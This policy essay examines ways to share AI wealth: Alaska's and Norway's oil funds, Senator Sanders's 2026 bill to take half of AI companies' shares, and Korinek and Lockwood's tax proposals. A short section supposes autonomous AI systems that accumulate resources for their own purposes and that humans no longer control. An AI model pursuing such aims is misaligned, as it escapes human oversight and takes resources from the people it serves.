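Alaska's dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people in work, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. These estimates come from *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), in which Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested the common expectation that unconditional payments make recipients work less. They compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began.

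Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend encourages some people to work less, while recipients' extra spending creates jobs for others. As evidence, they found that the effect on employment was more favourable in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere.

This is good evidence that a dividend of one or two thousand dollars doesn't lead large numbers of people to stop working, but much weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on. The boost to the local economy might also be smaller in a national scheme. Alaska's dividend comes mostly from investments outside the state, so it brings in money that Alaskans wouldn't otherwise have spent. A country that taxed its own companies to pay its citizens would partly be redistributing existing spending.

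The dividend's effect on poverty is hard to measure. Berman and Reamey found that census surveys miss many of the payments. More than 90% of Alaskans receive a dividend, but only about half of households report any "other income", the category where most people who report the dividend put it. Researchers have to correct for this and then compare each family's income, with and without the dividend, to the official poverty line. In a 2018 paper, Berman estimated that the dividend reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska from about 28% to 22%. The method assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend. The official poverty line also doesn't account for the high prices in rural Alaska or the food that many people there hunt or catch for themselves.

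The evidence that the dividend reduced inequality is only suggestive. Wielechowski's file cites the economist Scott Goldsmith, who found that between the early 1980s and the early 2000s the incomes of the poorest fifth of Alaskans grew by 25% and those of the richest fifth by 10%. In 38 other states, the incomes of the richest fifth grew faster than those of the poorest. Equal payments must narrow the relative gap somewhat, but the 2009 dividend was only about 3% of average income, and much else changed in Alaska's economy over those twenty years. Goldsmith called the dividend one factor in the decline of poverty.

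In budget terms, the dividend seems to have stopped crowding out public services in 2016. Before that year's veto, the dividend had first claim on the fund's earnings, and it grew to cost more than the schools. Since then, spending on services has reduced the money left for the dividend.

Legislators who wanted larger dividends said that cutting them would damage the economy. A slide in Wielechowski's file includes an estimate that diverting $1 billion from dividends could eliminate about 7,000 jobs. The economists Mouhcine Guettabi and Gunnar Knapp, who made the estimate, also concluded that cutting state government would eliminate more jobs, because the state would dismiss its own workers and contractors. They called their figures exploratory and looked only at the short run. The slide is therefore a poor argument for protecting the dividend at the expense of services.

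### Norway's fund without cheques

Norway has saved far more than Alaska and pays its citizens no dividend. Its oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per Norwegian, compared with about $124,000 per Alaskan in Alaska's fund. Norway puts all of the state's net oil and gas revenue into its fund, whereas Alaska has to save only a quarter of its royalties and similar income.

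The Norwegian government takes money from the fund to cover the gap between its spending and its other revenue, and parliament approves the amount in the ordinary budget. Since 2001 a guideline has limited this spending over time to the fund's expected return after inflation, set at 4% of the fund at first and 3% since 2017. Governments may spend more in a recession and are supposed to spend less in a boom. At the fund's present size, 3% is about $60 billion a year, or nearly $11,000 per person. Because this money goes into the government's budget, *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a guide to schemes for sharing AI wealth, places Norway's fund closer to universal public services than to a cash dividend.

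Norway's spending guideline is a political agreement, not a law, and the fund rests on an ordinary act of parliament. A Norwegian majority could legally spend the fund much more easily than Alaskans could spend their principal. It has not done so, which casts some doubt on the idea that a fund needs a dividend to survive. Berman and Reamey credit the dividend with protecting Alaska's principal, but the constitution would have protected it anyway. Norway also had advantages that are hard to copy, including broad agreement among its main parties and high taxes that pay for most of its government.

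Public services can give more to people who need more, such as someone with an expensive illness, while an equal cheque lets people decide for themselves what they need. It is also easier for people to see how much they receive from a cheque. An Alaskan can see at once that the dividend has halved, but a Norwegian would struggle to tell how much of a hospital the oil fund paid for.

### How far oil resembles AI

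Alaska collects royalties because companies drill on land that the state owns, so it could start its fund without taking anything from shareholders. AI companies belong to private investors, so a government that wants a share of their profits has to tax them, buy shares or persuade the companies to give some away. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) cites Alaska's dividend and declares AI a public resource too, which its opponents dispute.

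Oil companies also can't move an oilfield to avoid Alaska's royalties, though they can drill less. An AI company can build its next data centre abroad or move its headquarters, and it may be able to book its profits in another country. Public ownership of shares would help with this because, as Trammell and Ho point out, a state that owns part of a company receives its dividends wherever the company goes. If the state relied on taxes instead, it would have to keep the company, or at least its sales, where it could tax them.

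Alaska had a strong reason to save, because its oil will run out. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2025 APFC Annual Report* (2025) quotes the law's aim that mineral revenue should "benefit all generations of Alaskans". But the profits from AI might keep growing. If people in 2060 will be much richer than people today, saving most of the early gains for them would transfer money from poorer people to richer ones, and the workers who lose their jobs first would get the least. The main reason for a fund would then be to give the public a lasting share of ownership, more than to be fair between generations.

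A national fund would have to be very large to match even Alaska's modest dividend. Paying $1,200 a year to 340 million Americans would cost $408 billion. This would require a fund of about $8.2 trillion, assuming a 5% annual draw spent entirely on dividends. That is about sixteen times what a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth if the company were valued at $10 trillion. Alaska took fifty years to build its fund for fewer than 750,000 people, and it spends most of the draw on services.

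The Alaskan fund spreads its investments around the world, a feature that would be well worth copying. In the year to June 2026, it earned $10.1 billion on those investments and received only $535 million in mineral royalties, so Alaskans' dividends no longer depend much on how much oil the state pumps in a given year. If an AI fund sold most of its AI shares and bought a similarly broad mix of assets, the recipients of its dividends would have less reason to oppose safety rules that reduced AI companies' profits. But the fund would also give up votes in those companies and much of any further rise in their value.

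## The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund bill

The fund that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed in June 2026 would own only AI companies, whereas Alaska's fund spreads its money across many industries and countries. Sanders's fund would hold half of each company and use its votes to change what the companies do.

The idea behind the bill comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares instead of cash. Like the yearly share tax that Sam Altman suggested, this tax would reach companies that have no profits yet. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envisage a controlling stake for the public, but Senator Sanders set the rate at 50%.

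### Which companies would owe the tax

The U.S. Senate bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. This includes companies that run AI data centres, make the chips and computers inside them, sell large AI models, or develop advanced robots. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the Treasury would update each year.

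The chatbot companies would therefore supply only a small part of the fund. Senator Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, where Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator) uses a value of about $5 trillion for the chipmaker Nvidia in an example. Half of Nvidia would make up more than a third of the fund, whereas half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, at their valuations earlier in the year, would together make up about an eighth. If most of the gains from AI go to the owners of computers, as in the model by Growiec and colleagues, the bill would still reach those gains.

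Under the $200 million threshold, a company with AI receipts of $199 million owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes half its equity. A start-up just below the threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing or to split up, although the bill combines the receipts of companies under common ownership. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had mentioned graduated rates, which would reduce the problem.

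An American AI company couldn't necessarily avoid the bill by moving abroad. If a foreign company takes it over, the bill generally treats the buyer as American when the American company's former shareholders own more than half of it. The same applies if the buyer's managers mostly work in the United States and it does at least a quarter of its business there, measured by staff, pay, assets or income. The bill makes an exception for a group with substantial business in its new home country. The bill's definition of an AI company also doesn't exempt firms that were always foreign, but it is hard to see how the Treasury could make a Chinese company issue shares.

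Many of the largest AI companies also have other businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, would give them 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. The AI business could not lend to, own shares in, or share directors with a non-AI company, and no company with other lines of business could own it. The tax would then apply only to the AI business. Read literally, these rules would also stop Microsoft from keeping its 27% stake in OpenAI.

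Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) compares this separation to dividing online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon stopped making sense. A search engine that answers questions with a language model is hard to place on either side. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, adds that large technology companies fund AI research with their other profits, which a split would prevent. The objection is strong, especially given the 90-day deadline.

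### Half the shares, now and later

A company must pay the tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of all its shares. If it has *N* shares and issues *x* more to the Treasury, then *x*/(*N* + *x*) = 1/2, so *x* = *N*. The company has to double its share count, and a shareholder who owned 10% of it before the tax owns 5% afterward.

The Treasury receives the same mix of share classes that the company already has. If a founder holds special shares with ten votes each, the Treasury gets an equal number of those. A company can't reduce what it owes by buying back shares first, and it must issue the new shares even if its charter forbids it. The penalty for underpaying is calculated from a 60% stake instead of 50%.

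A company would owe more tax whenever it issued more shares, including shares it gives to employees as pay, although Senator Sanders calls this a one-time tax. For every share issued to anyone else, the Treasury would get one free. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, has a billion shares, and later needs to raise $100 billion from new investors. If nothing else changes its value, the ownership stakes would be as follows.

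| | Original shareholders | New investors | Treasury | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | $1,000 billion | None | None | $1,000 |
| After the tax | $500 billion | None | $500 billion | $500 |
| After raising $100 billion | $450 billion | $100 billion | $550 billion | $450 |

The new investors hold shares worth the $100 billion they paid, and the Treasury keeps half of a company now worth $1.1 trillion. The original shareholders lose $50 billion. They break even only if the company uses the $100 billion to add $200 billion to its value. Borrowing the money would not trigger the tax, so the bill would encourage AI companies to borrow, which makes them more likely to fail in a bad year.

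Axios also asks whether diluting pension funds and retirement accounts would take money from the people the bill is meant to help. It would, but most of them would probably get more back. The estimate of $7 trillion for half the companies implies a total value of $14 trillion, or about $41,000 for each of 340 million Americans. Anyone who owns less than that in AI shares, including through a pension, would lose less than their equal share of the fund is worth. This probably includes most people, since the richest tenth of households own about 87% of company shares and mutual funds. However, people own their retirement accounts, whereas households would benefit from their share of the fund only if Congress paid it out.

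### Seven commissioners

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from the House Speaker's lists. Some seats would go to people with particular backgrounds, such as labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five years, could not own AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years afterwards.

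The commission would vote all the fund's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those shares allow. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but would not be required to pursue profit. The directors it appoints could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

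With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. Many small shareholders don't vote, so the commission would often have a majority of the votes cast. OpenAI might be an exception, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors. The bill gives the commission only the seats that its shares entitle it to, so if the Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on its shares, the commission might hold half the equity and get no seats.

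The commission may not use its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. This is a sensible rule against a government-run cartel, but it could also prevent the commission from slowing AI down, which Senator Sanders wants the public to be able to do. No company wants to slow down alone, and a joint pause by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would arguably be coordination that the bill forbids.

A Supreme Court ruling seriously undermined the commission's independence 11 days after Senator Sanders introduced the bill. The bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners in this way, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The same day, the Court upheld similar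 protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

A new commission has no such tradition. It would carry out a mandate from Congress inside a government department and use its votes to constrain private companies, which could count as executive power. Its defenders could argue that voting shares is not executive power, since the commission would not make rules or take anyone to court. If the president could dismiss commissioners at will, he would have great influence over half the votes in every large AI company. The Senate could still refuse to confirm their replacements, and Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority for important decisions.

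### Five per cent of $7 trillion

The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of 340 million people. On this basis, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promises "more than $1,000 to everyone in America" in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

The bill's text says only that the money is "authorized to be appropriated", although the statement also describes the benefits as guaranteed. Congress must pass a separate appropriation before any of it can be spent. The bill lists direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment as uses for the money. Each Congress could therefore send out the whole amount as cheques, spend it all on hospitals, or appropriate nothing. Alaska's legislature has had much the same discretion over the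 state's dividend since 2017.

This gives later voters a great deal of control, but families could not count on the money. An ordinary law would create the fund, so a later Congress could also abolish it.

Even if Congress wants to make payouts, the fund would need cash, because the bill bars any payout that requires selling shares. Senator Sanders told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the fund would own half of each company, it would receive half of any shareholder dividend. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or 5% of their total value. If they paid out 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, about $206 per person.

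The commission could vote for larger dividends. However, for each dollar that reached the public, another would go to private shareholders, and the companies would have two dollars less to spend on research, safety or wages. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested borrowing against the shares instead. Borrowing $350 billion a year would add up to $1.75 trillion of debt in five years, before interest, or a quarter of the fund's original value. Borrowing might work if the shares kept rising, but it would be dangerous if they fell.

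The commission might also be free to sell some of the fund's shares. Axios and Roll Call both report that the bill forbids sales, but the text rules out only payouts that *require* a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in a later article, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, that regular sales need not weaken the fund's influence because its stake would be so large. That is doubtful over long periods. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year and received no new ones, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

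### When AI shares fall

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) by the financial site 24/7 Wall St. OpenAI, which isn't listed, accepted a valuation about 11% below the one it had sought in September.

The federal budget year begins in October, and the bill bases each year's payout on the average of the fund's month-end values in that year. The table assumes that the fund was worth $7 trillion at the end of September, fell steadily for two months, and then stayed level until the following September.

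| Size of the fall | Average value used | Authorised payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.00 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| 11%, like OpenAI's valuation | $6.26 trillion | $313 billion | $921 |
| 25%, like chip stocks | $5.32 trillion | $266 billion | $782 |
| 25%, with a five-year average | $6.66 trillion | $333 billion | $980 |

A monthly average protects people from one bad week but not from a bad year. If the bill used a five-year average, as Alaska now does for its yearly draw, a 25% fall in prices would cut the first year's payment by about $49 instead of $247. But if prices never recovered, the fund would overpay for several years.

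Senator Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a family that had come to rely on $1,029 a year would notice a drop to $782. Schena (2026), who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, warns in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that AI companies need a lot of cash and have uncertain prospects.

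One argument for concentrating the fund in AI, though, is that it would insure people against losing their jobs to AI. If AI replaces many workers and makes its owners rich, the fund would pay most when people most needed it. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund would shrink, but more people would still have their jobs. A diversified fund would provide weaker insurance. The argument fails if AI becomes a cheap commodity, because competition could then wipe out AI companies' profits while their products still replaced workers. The fund would be worth little just when many people had lost their wages.

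### Why half should belong to the public

The bill's findings, which explain its purpose, call AI "a public resource" whose value comes from humanity's books, songs, code, research and conversations. They accuse a few "oligarchs" of essentially stealing this work. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) identifies two further reasons in an article by Senator Sanders: voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and the returns could pay for dividends or the welfare state.

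Ilya Somin, a libertarian legal scholar, replies in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the argument from shared knowledge would justify taking almost anything. Houses, cars and refrigerators depend on earlier discoveries, and his own work on democracy draws on earlier ideas, some of them from ancient Greece. He thinks that if companies broke copyright law, the authors should sue them, because giving shares to the government does not help the authors.

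The argument for the bill is more specific than Somin acknowledges. AI developers copy enormous numbers of particular works, whereas a refrigerator maker uses general knowledge of physics. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also doubt that lawsuits would compensate most creators, because each case requires a detailed factual inquiry. They think the copying wrongs society as a whole and therefore calls for a payment to everyone.

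But even if that is right, it doesn't explain why the public should get exactly half, and it doesn't apply to most of the companies that would owe the tax. Nvidia, for example, makes chips, which aren't built from stolen writing. Taking half of Nvidia would have to be justified by the size of its gains or the need for public control. The payments would also go only to people in the United States, although the findings conclude that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity".

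The findings also list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI fund. None of the quoted passages endorses a compulsory transfer of half the shares, and Musk suggested federal cheques rather than a fund.

### A tax or a confiscation?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation. Somin argues that the plan would clearly violate it. The government couldn't seize half of someone's house by calling the seizure a tax, and he thinks the same is true of half a company. He also points out that taxes normally raise money, whereas a main purpose of this plan is to gain control. If the courts agreed with him, the government would have to pay market value for the shares, so the fund would cost the public as much as it was worth.

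Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that new shares dilute the value of existing ones but do not confiscate them. Taxes in kind also have a precedent, since in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay. The Court regarded the shells as ordinary articles of commerce.

They accept that the law is unsettled. Under one test, the government is taxing when it imposes a general liability and collects something interchangeable, like money. It is taking property when it demands a specific asset. No court has decided which category shares fall into. Traders treat listed shares almost like cash, but OpenAI's shares are not listed. Opponents could also call the levy a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

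The bill seems harder to defend than the professors' original plan. Unlike oyster shells, shares carry votes, and the case for treating shares like money is weaker when the government wants them largely for the control they bring. A smaller stake without votes might have a better chance in court, but Senator Sanders would lose much of what he wants.

### Would investors stay away?

R Street warns that the bill's levy would take money AI companies need to reinvest. This warning rests partly on a misreading of the levy as a tax on gross receipts. Receipts only determine which companies owe the levy, and handing over new shares takes no cash out of the company.

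The worry about investment is still justified. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect investment to fall, though they think AI is lucrative enough to withstand the tax. They had a smaller stake in mind, and a 50% stake, with a further charge on each later share issue, could greatly reduce investment in companies that rely on selling shares, as OpenAI does. Investors might also fear that a government that has taken half will later take more.

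Less investment would be bad for people who want AI's benefits soon, but might suit those who think the companies are moving too fast. Senator Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new data centres. R Street points out that the moratorium fits badly with a fund whose value depends on AI's growth. A supporter could consistently want both, but would have to accept a fund worth less than $7 trillion.

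Lenders might also become careless if they expected the government to rescue companies it half owned. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money. R Street cites government-sponsored lenders whose bonds stated that the United States did not guarantee them, yet the government helped these lenders when they got into trouble. The danger would be greater if the bill also encouraged AI companies to borrow.

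### The state as owner and regulator

Nathan Sanders and Schneier share the senator's goals, but they think public ownership would make the government less willing to restrain AI companies. A government that gained from higher share prices would have reason to relax rules, tolerate the mistreatment of workers and users, and protect its companies from competitors. If Nvidia wanted to sell more chips abroad, the fund's managers might support the sales as eagerly as any private investor.

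A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would lower the authorised annual payout by $35 billion, or about $103 per person. R Street expects presidents to push for high payouts before elections. A president who could dismiss the commissioners and appointed the regulators would be well placed to do so.

The senator would presumably reply that his commission has different instructions from an ordinary investor. It must promote safety and worker welfare, and its directors may put these ahead of profit. This protects decisions inside the companies, at least while the commissioners take their instructions seriously. It does much less to protect decisions in Congress, whose members would write the safety laws and also answer to voters who received the payments.

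Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as evidence. Its fund holds large stakes in oil companies, which don't seem to have become greener as a result, and they argue that dependence on those companies has held back the country's climate policy. But Norway also earns a lot from its own oil and gas, so it would have a reason to protect the industry even if its fund owned no oil shares. The example is therefore better evidence that a government can become dependent on an industry's profits than that share ownership causes the dependence.

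They would prefer to tax the energy that data centres use, and to have governments build public AI models that compete with private ones, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. They concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best private models on performance, so it has put little pressure on those companies so far. Revenue from an energy tax would also grow with the number of data centres. Any government that shares in AI's profits has some interest in protecting them, but a fund that pays every voter from the value of a few named companies makes that interest unusually strong and easy to see.

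Other critics worry more that the government would abuse its power over AI companies than that it would be too friendly to them. Somin asks the bill's progressive supporters whether they would want President Trump to control the AI industry. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre, describes a similar debate in the 1930s over whether the new Social Security system should invest its reserves in private companies. Business groups opposed the idea, some supporters of the New Deal shared their concerns, and Congress restricted the reserves to government bonds.

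The same essay praises Canada's public pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion. Its board, not elected politicians, chooses the managers and investments, and changing its founding law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. But Canada designed its fund to keep politics out of business decisions, while Senator Sanders wants public priorities to shape them. Copying Canada's design would better protect the AI fund from political abuse, but it would also remove most of the democratic control that Sanders wants the fund to provide.

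Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the realistic alternative to the bill is a voluntary deal, such as the stake that OpenAI and the White House have discussed, and that this would be worse. They expect companies to negotiate such deals in secret, giving up shares without votes in return for lighter regulation. A law would at least apply the same public terms to every company. The federal government has already made about 30 investments in companies since January 2025. These are worth $27 billion in total, and the bill's fund would be about 260 times as large. Schena notes that no rule directs the income from the existing investments to any particular purpose.

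### Polls and prospects

About two-thirds of Americans supported the idea when a pollster described it in one sentence. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, as the bill came out, whether they supported legislation requiring AI companies to give half their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". Half the sample read that Senator Sanders had proposed it, and the rest read only that "a Senator" had.

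| Response | Sanders named (841 people) | "A Senator" (849 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 24% | 21% |
| Somewhat support | 40% | 48% |
| Somewhat oppose | 21% | 20% |
| Strongly oppose | 15% | 12% |

Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The question didn't mention the cost to shareholders, the government's votes or the forced break-ups, and it had no "don't know" option. When the same survey let people say they were unsure about AI companies' motives for proposing regulation, a third did. The result therefore shows that many people like the general idea, but it doesn't show that they would support the bill after a campaign against it. JUST Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports a similar level of support for sharing the gains in general.

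Direct regulation, which wouldn't require the public to own any shares, was more popular. In the Verasight survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system it found to pose a risk.

The bill, S. 4825, went to committee on the day Senator Sanders introduced it, according to U.S. Senate records, and does not appear to have advanced since. Roll Call judged in June that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

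## Taxes, cash payments and personal shares in AI capital

Senator Sanders's bill would require forced break-ups, a new commission and probably a long court fight. A government could instead share the gains from AI with tools it already has, by taxing them and paying the money out. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out which taxes would do this best at two stages of AI's development. In stage 1, AI replaces most human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In stage 2, autonomous AI systems also consume a growing share of output, for example by building more computers.

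### Stage 1: taxing what people spend

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, which becomes a problem if wages shrink as a share of income. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of national output, is *L*/(1 + *εL*), where *L* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 42% of output at a labour share of 53%, but only 9.5% at a labour share of 10%. American governments collect about 25% of output in tax, more than any wage tax could raise if the labour share fell below about 29%.

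Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes instead. They prove that a constant tax on spending has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, someone with $100,000 in savings can buy only $80,000 worth of goods, as if the government had taken a fifth of the savings. Wages lose a fifth of their buying power too. People who live off their investments therefore pay the tax, but it doesn't penalise them for saving, because the rate is the same whenever they spend.

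A tax on investment income penalises saving. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. If the government takes 40% of each year's return, it grows to $243. The saver loses 44% of what she could have bought, while someone who spends the $100 today loses nothing. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a government should not tax the normal return on capital, which is the return investors need before they will invest, and should tax consumption and rents instead. Rents could come from monopoly power, or from things nobody can make more of, such as land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits and perhaps some unique datasets.

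In Korinek and Lockwood's model, replacing a tax on normal returns with a higher consumption tax can leave everyone at least as well off. But this result assumes that people's relative earning power never changes and that they can borrow freely. A translator who loses her career to AI fits neither assumption, and Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that the result may fail in such cases.

Poor people spend more of their income than rich people do, so a consumption tax on its own falls hardest on them. Korinek and Lockwood would pay the revenue out equally, which more than reverses this. If nobody worked, an extremely high consumption tax with equal payments would make everyone's consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment. Real governments would hit limits long before that, because people would evade the tax or do more for themselves at home to avoid buying things. Replacing all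 current American taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5%. When a government can't raise the rate further, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on normal returns as well.

The economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that consumption taxes will probably matter more but doubts that equal cash payments are the best use of the money. He suggests paying people to work, including at tasks that have personal meaning but earn nothing today. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research that supports requiring work only if it benefits other people or workers underestimate how much it benefits them. Otherwise, people do better if they can take the money and decide for themselves whether to work.

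### Stage 2: harvesting from autonomous AI

A consumption tax stops working if people no longer consume much of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood imagine that a few people own the AI industry, already have nearly everything they want, and reinvest almost all their profits. Alternatively, AI systems might accumulate resources for purposes of their own. In both cases, the government would have to tax the capital directly.

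Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their model, the best share to take each year is 1 − *β*, where *β* is the value people place on welfare next year relative to the same welfare this year.

Suppose *β* is 0.96, which means that people discount the future by about 4% a year. This year has a weight of 1, next year 0.96, the year after 0.9216, and so on. These weights add up to 25. Because the model measures welfare by the logarithm of consumption, the best plan divides today's resources among the years in proportion to their weights. This year's portion is 1/25, or 4%. The government takes that and leaves the rest to grow. Next year it faces the same problem and takes 4% of what it then has. For any *β*, the weights add up to 1/(1 − *β*), so this year's portion is 1 − *β*.

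With logarithmic welfare, the growth rate doesn't affect the best rate because two effects cancel exactly. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer, so they need the money less. If welfare is instead minus one divided by consumption, extra consumption loses its value faster and the effects no longer cancel. The best rate is then about 11% when capital grows by 20% a year before tax.

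The table shows what people receive from an initial stock of 100 at that growth rate.

| Share taken each year | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.6 | 31 |
| 4% | 4 | 16.5 | 68 |
| 11% | 11 | 21.2 | 41 |

The 4% rate applies to the whole stock of capital, not just to profits, so the tax takes more than 4% of the gain. If a stock of 100 grows to 120, the tax takes 4.8, which is 24% of the gain. The right rate depends on how much people today care about people in the future, and voters seem better placed than economists to decide that.

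Weinzierl asks why AI systems that humans no longer controlled would let humans tax them. The model leaves this question open because it assumes that the government can collect the taxes. If humans are still in control, he finds stage 2 much less radical than it sounds, since most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits. He thinks they do so partly because such taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that standard tax theory leaves out.

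### Taxing chips, robots and tokens

Several proposals would tax visible parts of an AI economy, such as chips and robots. Korinek and Lockwood ask whether each tax would fall on consumer goods or on goods businesses use for production. Chips and robots are mostly capital, so taxing them in stage 1 would discourage companies from building them. In stage 2, the same taxes become useful because they reach the assets autonomous AI depends on.

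A token tax would charge for the small pieces of text that a language model generates. When households pay it on chatbot subscriptions, it is an ordinary consumption tax and suits stage 1. But it would also make research more expensive for a drug company that uses AI, so Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, as value-added taxes already do.

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have also made an argument for robot taxes that is unrelated to revenue. They argue that taxing machines that replace workers would encourage inventors to build tools that help workers instead. This could raise wages before any redistribution, but this approach stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

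### Why not take the wealth once?

In theory, the best way to tax capital is with a one-time levy that its owners don't expect. Such a levy raises money without preventing any investment, because a data centre that already exists will keep running whether its owners keep all of it or half of it. Senator Sanders's 50% share tax resembles such a levy, except that it also applies to shares issued later.

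But the government would have just as good a reason to impose the levy again the next year, and investors know this. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth $120 million. An investor who sees a 40% chance of another 50% levy expects to end up with only $96 million (0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 60), so she doesn't build it. The government loses the data centre even if it never intended a second levy. Economists call this a time consistency problem. It arises because the government, rather than the company, can't make its promise believable. Korinek and Lockwood consider a surprise levy impractical for this reason and because owners would see it as expropriation.

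Eichengreen, in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, argues that a levy needn't reduce later saving if it responds to an event that outsiders can verify and the government doesn't control. But he warns that in practice owners delay the levy and move their money abroad in the meantime. O’Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, is more optimistic, noting that Eichengreen concentrated on levies after the First World War and that many levies after the Second raised much more money. West Germany set its rate at 50%. The war was obviously an exceptional event, so taxpayers could believe that the levies were exceptional too.

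AI would make a less convincing exception. Nobody can say exactly when an AI windfall begins, and the profits might keep growing, so a government would be tempted to impose another levy. Owners have also had plenty of warning, because politicians and AI companies have openly discussed public stakes since at least June 2026. O'Donovan notes that a government could base the levy on wealth at an earlier date, which would make last-minute avoidance harder but wouldn't reassure owners about future levies.

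Korinek and Lockwood suggest acquiring a share of AI companies early, through a public wealth fund or personal shareholdings. They group windfall clauses with these measures, as a voluntary way for companies to prepare. Like Senator Sanders's fund, these stakes would work as insurance, because they would pay most when wage taxes failed to raise enough revenue. Unless companies donate the shares, though, the public has to pay for them. The market price already reflects the profits investors expect, so a government that pays it comes out ahead only if AI proves more profitable than expected.

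### Taxing spenders or taxing owners

Growiec and colleagues rank the instruments differently. They expect nearly all income to go to the owners of computers and robots under full automation, so they ask whether each instrument narrows the gaps in wealth and income.

The comparison includes universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, and universal basic capital (UBC), which gives each person income-earning assets. An equal payment raises everyone's income by the same amount, so whether it narrows the gap between rich and poor depends on who pays for it. The table shows the long-run effects of each tax, assuming that the government pays out the revenue equally.

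| Instrument | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | No change | Falls |
| Permits to build computers and robots | No change | Falls |
| Tax on energy or land | No change | Falls, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | No change | Falls, but less reliably |
| Tax on tokens | No change | No change |

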